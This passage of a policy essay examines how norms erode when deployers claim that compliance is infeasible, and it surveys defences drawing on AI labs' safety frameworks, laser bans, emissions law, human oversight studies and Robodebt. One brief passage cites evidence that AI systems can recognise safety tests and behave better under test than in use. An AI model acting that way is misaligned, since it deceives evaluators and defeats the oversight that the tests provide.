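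OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that monitoring the model was infeasible. It had chosen not to do so, and it soon published an estimate that monitoring would take about 20 per cent more computing, enough to extend a 100-day training run to about 120 days on the same hardware. That is expensive, but having published the figure, OpenAI could hardly call monitoring impossible.

A more demanding norm is still taking shape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new AI abilities are unpredictable, which makes it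 hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That may be true, but regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or keep a reactor switched off if the evidence is too weak, and a company can likewise choose not to train a model.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

OpenAI's September pause is some evidence against the claim that a leading company cannot stop alone, but it lasted only eleven days, so it is little evidence of what a year's pause would do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself described the decision as a competitive disadvantage. The company now wants rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before going beyond agreed limits, but it has not specified the limits or how to pass the check. Anthropic also states in its policy that outside governance of all the leading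 developers is the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

Common rules would address a weakness in the second test, which concerns who caused the inability. Anthropic can truthfully point to competitors that would overtake it, and each competitor can point to Anthropic. They all keep the race going, though none of them created it alone. If each company's conduct counts as an outside constraint on the others, they can all lower their standards without any of them being responsible.

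The companies do fairly well on openness, since they publish their policies and explain major changes. They do worse on authority, because the people exposed to a catastrophic risk have no say in these policies. Some governments have begun to turn such policies into legal duties. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and give reasons for any material change. But Anthropic addresses these laws in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) did the same in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies can therefore still weaken their most ambitious commitments without outside approval.

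## Defences and how well they work

People can defend a norm against narrowing at three points: before a system is deployed, when a deployer argues that compliance is infeasible, and once the system is in use. Most of the evidence about these defences comes from older technologies, because it is too early to tell whether most of them work with AI.

### Prohibiting a technology early

The earliest time to act is before anyone has a product to defend. Governments did so with blinding lasers, which are designed to destroy eyesight permanently. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts how the International Committee of the Red Cross convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, and later warned governments that such a weapon would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle". Participants argued that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, after which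 their own soldiers would face the same lasers. This argument helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. In 1995 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind.

The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held well. Crootof (2015) noted in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict. The Chinese company Norinco built about 22 portable lasers intended mainly to blind people, but stopped production in 2000.

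Campaigners want to repeat the success of the laser ban with autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, cites the ban as proof that early action works. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting where, when and against which targets armed forces may use the rest.

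Crootof doubts that the laser ban is a useful model. She draws on her own study of weapons bans and a similar one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for example, if armed forces have other ways to achieve the same result, if none of them depends on the weapon yet, and if outsiders can tell when somebody breaks the ban. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions, while the only one autonomous weapons clearly met was that people were campaigning against them.

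The ICRC's proposal answers part of this objection, since it would restrict missile defences without banning them. But the ICRC's paper also calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", so governments can no longer act before anyone uses them. The ICRC regretted that the November conference in Geneva did not open treaty negotiations (ICRC, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the consensus rule let a few others block negotiations.

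A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also cites the laser ban as a precedent. Governments would probably find that treaty much harder to accept, because they would be giving up something far more useful than a laser.

### Making compliance a condition of use

A government can also let companies develop a technology but require a permit to use it. California does this with driverless cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company soon halted its driverless cars across the country, and in December 2024 its owner, General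 Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The department only had to find that the cars were unsafe, without deciding what reasonable care means for a car with a person trapped under it. Cruise bore the consequences of its cars' shortcomings. The Medicare rule that bars insurers from ending care based on a prediction alone similarly makes the company using a system bear the consequences of that system's limits.

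However, permits depend on what the regulator knows. The department said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, and that it had learned of the footage from another agency. Cruise disputed that, but later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. A regulator would find it even harder to notice a benefits model giving claimants the wrong reasons, because there would be no video of the mistake.

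### Requiring more than existing products can do

Lawmakers can set a requirement that no product meets yet and give companies a deadline. According to Equitable Growth (2016), the US Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the country's most famous example of such a "technology-forcing" law.

Earlier American laws tied limits on car exhaust to what existing technology could achieve, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay it. Congress then required 1975 models to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit described these standards as designed to "force the state of the art".

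Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters widely in 1975, but Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency kept postponing the full limits. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. The original nitrogen oxide limit for 1976 was 0.4 grams per mile, but Congress relaxed it to 1.0 in 1977, and carmakers did not have to meet 0.4 until the 1990s.

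The three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once, was the device that could meet the original limits. Companies outside the car industry, mainly catalyst manufacturers, developed its core technology. They could make a lot of money if the limits were achievable, so the government did not have to rely on carmakers' opinions about what was possible.

Cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, and Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to the catalytic converter. Later rules also contributed. But without a legal limit on emissions, carmakers would have had little reason to fit converters, because a driver gains almost nothing from their own car's cleaner exhaust.

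The method suits norms whose purpose an inspector can measure. For instance, a legislature could cap, from 2030, the rate at which driverless cars injure people away from marked crossings. It would struggle to do the same for "undue hardship", because lawyers disagree about which debtors should qualify.

Companies may also cheat on the measurement. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing their safety. A system might therefore behave better in a test than in use even if nobody had programmed it to.

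### Human oversight

Many governments allow a system that meets only part of a norm if a person supervises it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials must be free to overrule it, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argued that policies requiring human oversight rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which most people cannot do. He also thought the policies could do harm. A promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, and when something goes wrong, the official using the system is blamed instead of the agency or the vendor.

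A norm can lose its substance without any change to its wording. The law may still require an official to decide each benefits claim, but the official has three minutes per claim and a recommended answer on the screen. This can happen without anyone arguing for a narrower reading of the law, and a judge who reads the agency's procedures will find a human decision in every case.

Newer experiments mostly support Green. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

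People do not defer to computers in every setting, though. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested nearly 3,000 people in the Netherlands, almost half of them civil servants, and found that they followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. So the problem may be receiving any recommendation, whether from an algorithm or a person.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination did help when people were better than the AI at the task. This gives agencies a reason to send people the kinds of cases that software handles badly, instead of asking them to approve everything. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so there may now be fewer such cases.

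An invented example shows how little human review can reduce errors. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and gets 5,000 wrong. Reviewers check every claim and correct a fifth of the errors, or 1,000, but they also overturn 1 per cent of the 95,000 correct decisions, adding 950 new errors. After 100,000 reviews, the agency has 4,950 errors instead of 5,000.

An agency can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in the work they check. Airports do this with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the agency should not count their approval as a safeguard. It could give them more time and independent information, or stop using the software for those decisions. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on basing military targeting decisions on AI until,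 among other things, armed forces keep the systems' speed and scale within users' "cognitive capacities".

Green proposes instead to move the scrutiny from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the plan. This puts the burden in a better place, but officials who already want a product will usually manage to write a justification for it. The evidence that oversight works would matter more than the justification, because outsiders could check it.

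### Training AI systems to follow the law's purpose

Another approach is to build systems that can meet more of the norm's requirements. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues survey what they call legal alignment, the effort to design AI systems that comply with law, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, or use legal concepts as a model for trustworthy behaviour. Such a system would refuse to make fraudulent claims about a product even if fraud law did not apply to software.

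For open-textured norms, the methods of interpretation matter most. When the wording of a duty doesn't settle a case, a system could consult the duty's purpose. For example, a system might be asked to write to a claimant after misreading her rent. The duty to give reasons exists so that people can find such errors, so a system that consulted this purpose might reopen the claim instead of writing a persuasive letter about her savings.

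There is little evidence so far that this works. Kolt and colleagues write that AI systems cannot yet reason well enough to apply general principles such as fairness in this way, although they expect improvement. Katz and Zamir's experiments are also some reason for caution, because models told to follow the law gave almost no weight to justice.

A more capable system could still entrench one interpretation of a disputed norm. Kolt and colleagues list as a design decision the choice between interpretive methods that stick closely to a law's text and those that consider its purpose. Judges have argued about this for generations, but a developer's choice would apply to everyone who uses the model. A model designed to consider purpose also relies on someone's view of what that purpose is.

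Some technical work increases this risk. Luxi He and colleagues (2025) used lawyers' methods for interpreting statutes to clarify the written principles that guide AI systems, and found that different interpreters then agreed more often. This helps when the disagreement comes from careless drafting. But when people disagree because nobody with authority has decided the question, a system should report the competing readings and pass the case to someone who can choose between them.

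Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and say it is no substitute for regulating the companies that build and use AI. That seems right, because even a system that interprets the law well doesn't stop its deployer from asking for a weaker law.

### Testing claims of infeasibility

The American car limits also show how a law can deal with such requests. Congress included what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch", which let the EPA suspend the limits for one year. The EPA could do this only if the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare, the companies had made "all good faith efforts" to comply, and the applicant had established that effective technology was not available. The agency also had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences, so it did not depend entirely on the industry for information.

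Five companies applied in 1972, and the EPA turned them all down. It had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles the law required. The agency adjusted the companies' figures for fuel, wear and other factors, and predicted that cars could probably comply by 1975.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the EPA could rely on predictions, but sent the case back in February 1973. According to ELR's summary of *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges found that the carmakers had shown the technology was unavailable, and that the EPA had failed to rebut their evidence. They also thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more damage than wrongly granting one, because a large part of the economy depended on the car industry.

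Putting the burden of proof on a deployer is therefore less protective than it sounds. The companies had run most of the tests, and the EPA complained that they often submitted results without adequately describing the car. A stricter law could require regulators to disregard undocumented tests. It could also state which mistake is worse, because otherwise judges will decide that themselves, and the harm to a large industry is easier to see than the harm from slightly dirtier air.

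The requirement of good-faith efforts served much the same purpose as the contract-law doctrine of self-created frustration, because a company that had neglected the research could not benefit from the lack of results. But the EPA expressly left open whether the carmakers had met it, though its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, suggested that they had slowed progress by keeping their suppliers at arm's length. It is hard to prove what a company would have invented if it had tried harder, and much easier to identify an armed force's choice to allow 20 seconds to check a target.

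### Exemptions that expire

After the ruling, Ruckelshaus granted a one-year suspension with stricter interim limits. His decision, printed in the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), made California a testing ground by setting limits that he expected to require converters on every new passenger car sold there. California accounted for about a tenth of the country's new car sales, so manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters without risking a national shortage.

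| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Even outside California, the interim limits cut the pollution allowed from a new car roughly in half. The original limits also stayed in the statute, so everyone could see how far the cars fell short. This visibility is the main advantage of a dated exemption over a new reading of the norm. A court can do something similar on a smaller scale by excusing a single breach.

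The weakness of a delay with a fixed end date is that it can be renewed. Congress and the EPA postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for cars four times between 1973 and 1977, and each delay made the next request look more normal. Still, carmakers eventually met both limits. Lawmakers could make renewal harder by requiring a fresh vote and new evidence each time. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI also has fixed end dates, but it imposes no lighter version of those duties in the meantime.

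### Non-regression clauses and technical proxies

Some environmental laws go further and forbid officials to reduce protection. Since 2016, French law has included a principle of non-regression, under which environmental protection may only improve, given current scientific and technical knowledge. In December 2017, France's highest administrative court used this principle to strike down parts of a decree that exempted some sports and leisure projects from environmental assessment.

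The principle binds ministers and agencies but not parliament. In 2020, after a virus damaged the sugar beet crop, parliament passed a law allowing exceptions until July 2023 to a ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. The Constitutional Council upheld that law, but in August 2025 it struck down a new exception for a related insecticide under the constitution's Environment Charter. The new exception was neither temporary nor limited to particular crops, which suggests that an expiry date can help an exception survive in court.

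A similar clause for AI would be most useful against guidance and technical standards, which can narrow a duty without a parliamentary vote. It should protect a norm's purpose, not the method used to achieve it, and require anyone proposing a change to show that the purpose would still be served. A clause that protected methods would have stopped Swedish hospitals from replacing one of two radiologists with software, even though the trial suggested that women were at least as well protected.

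Lawmakers can also weaken a norm by defining its targets with a technical proxy, such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these proxies because they are easy to measure. But the same model can write children's stories or screen tenants, and its size is a poor measure of the harm in either case. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, call the resulting rules broad but shallow. They recommend using such proxies sparingly and regulating uses and their effects instead.

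Their argument is persuasive for duties, but less so for deciding whom to inspect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A regulator with a small staff needs a way to choose which models to examine first, and this threshold takes little effort to apply. As with the American casualty cut-offs, the danger is that people start to treat the number as the limit of what is acceptable.

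### Appeals, skills and scheduled reviews

Once a system is in use, the people it affects can challenge its decisions. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why this may not be enough. From 2015, the government used simple software to find benefit overpayments. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the software often spread annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits.

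From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that such averages could not prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings in those cases but kept using the averages. An appeal would have brought the question into public view, but the government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not concede in the Federal Court that a debt of this kind was unlawful until November 2019. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

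Individual appeals worked for the people who brought them but left the proxy in place. A public ruling can do much more. One man's complaint in *Google Spain* changed what every search engine had to do. Agencies should therefore have to publish rulings against their systems and apply them to everyone in the same position. Human review of complaints, one of the safeguards in *Poland v Parliament*, helps only if somebody also looks for patterns in the complaints.

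Deployers can also preserve the skills people need to apply the older norm. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It had to rebuild a course it could have kept running cheaply.

What people practise matters, because some skills fade more than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' hand-flying skills had held up much better than the mental skills that autopilots tend to weaken. For a caseworker, practising the mental skills means deciding a claim from the beginning rather than signing a finished decision. An agency with 100,000 claims a year could reserve 5 per cent for caseworkers to decide unaided, though nobody has shown how much practice is enough. At two hours each, these claims would take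 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time staff, and would also give the agency human decisions to compare with the software's.

Reviews can raise a norm as technology improves. Under Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, officials base the whole industry's efficiency target on the most efficient appliance on the market. Air conditioners became about two-thirds more efficient between 1997 and 2004. Under a similar programme for AI, once one company's self-driving cars could reliably detect people away from crossings, every company's cars would soon have to.

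Top Runner gives companies a reason to hold back improvements, however, because a better product raises everyone's costs. The American carmakers had allegedly agreed to hold back in this way. Officials may also fail to carry out reviews. American law requires the EPA to review its main air-quality limits every five years, but it left the limit for lead unchanged from 1978 to 2008. It then cut the limit by 90%, after campaigners had sued and a court ordered it to complete the review. Outsiders probably need a right to enforce a duty to review.

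### What the defences cost

Each of these defences can delay something useful. A country that screens a million women a year might find about 1,400 fewer cancers if it waited another year for more evidence, going by the detection rates in the full Swedish mammogram trial. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, but others would be more dangerous by the time a doctor found them.

Norms that are hard to change can also remain in place after the facts that justified them have changed. Just Security criticises the laser ban for this reason, arguing that advances in treating blindness undermine the claim that victims could never recover. It would prefer law that states principles instead of denouncing particular technologies. The ban also permits lasers that kill while prohibiting those designed to blind, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre". But its narrow wording made it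 easy to obey, and a broader principle would have left more room to argue that a given laser was acceptable.

A strict norm can reward people who ignore it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests, competing with companies that had paid for proper controls. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, some of the states most reluctant to accept binding rules are among those with the most advanced weapons. Careful deployers will press for weaker rules if they lose business to careless ones, so enforcement protects the norm as well as the people it covers.

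Strict rules can help those who comply. When Ruckelshaus suspended the limits on car emissions in 1973, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, were planning to sell cars with new engines that polluted less than conventional ones and needed no catalytic converter. Ruckelshaus thought the market would favour better technology as the rules pushed conventional engines to their limits.

The table rates the evidence for each defence by how well the defence has protected a norm in practice and how closely the cases resemble the use of AI.

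| Defence | Step it interrupts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early prohibition | An open norm applies | Strong for blinding lasers; weak for AI, which is more useful and already widespread |
| Compliance as a condition of use | Deployment of a system that meets only part of the norm | Moderate; depends on what the regulator can find out |
| Technology-forcing limits | Deployment of a system that meets only part of the norm | Strong where inspectors can measure the harm; untested for norms like undue hardship |
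| Human oversight | Deployment of a system that meets only part of the norm | Extensive and mostly discouraging; better where people outperform the system |
| Legal alignment | Deployment of a system that meets only part of the norm | Weak; mostly proposals and early experiments |
| Burden of proof on the deployer | The infeasibility argument | Mixed; the carmakers carried the burden and still won in court |
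| No reliance on self-created infeasibility | The infeasibility argument | Established in contract law; little tested against deployers of AI |
| Excuses and dated exemptions | A narrower reading | Moderate; two car limits survived four postponements, but Congress relaxed a third |
| Non-regression clauses | A narrower reading | Moderate against French regulators; untested for AI |
| Sparing use of technical proxies | A narrower reading | Weak; good arguments but little measurement |
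| Appeals | Wider deployment | Good for people who appeal; weak for everyone else unless rulings apply generally |
| Keeping human skills | Wider deployment | Weak; plausible, but nobody knows how much practice is enough |
| Scheduled reviews | Wider deployment | Moderate for appliances; unreliable where nobody can enforce the schedule |
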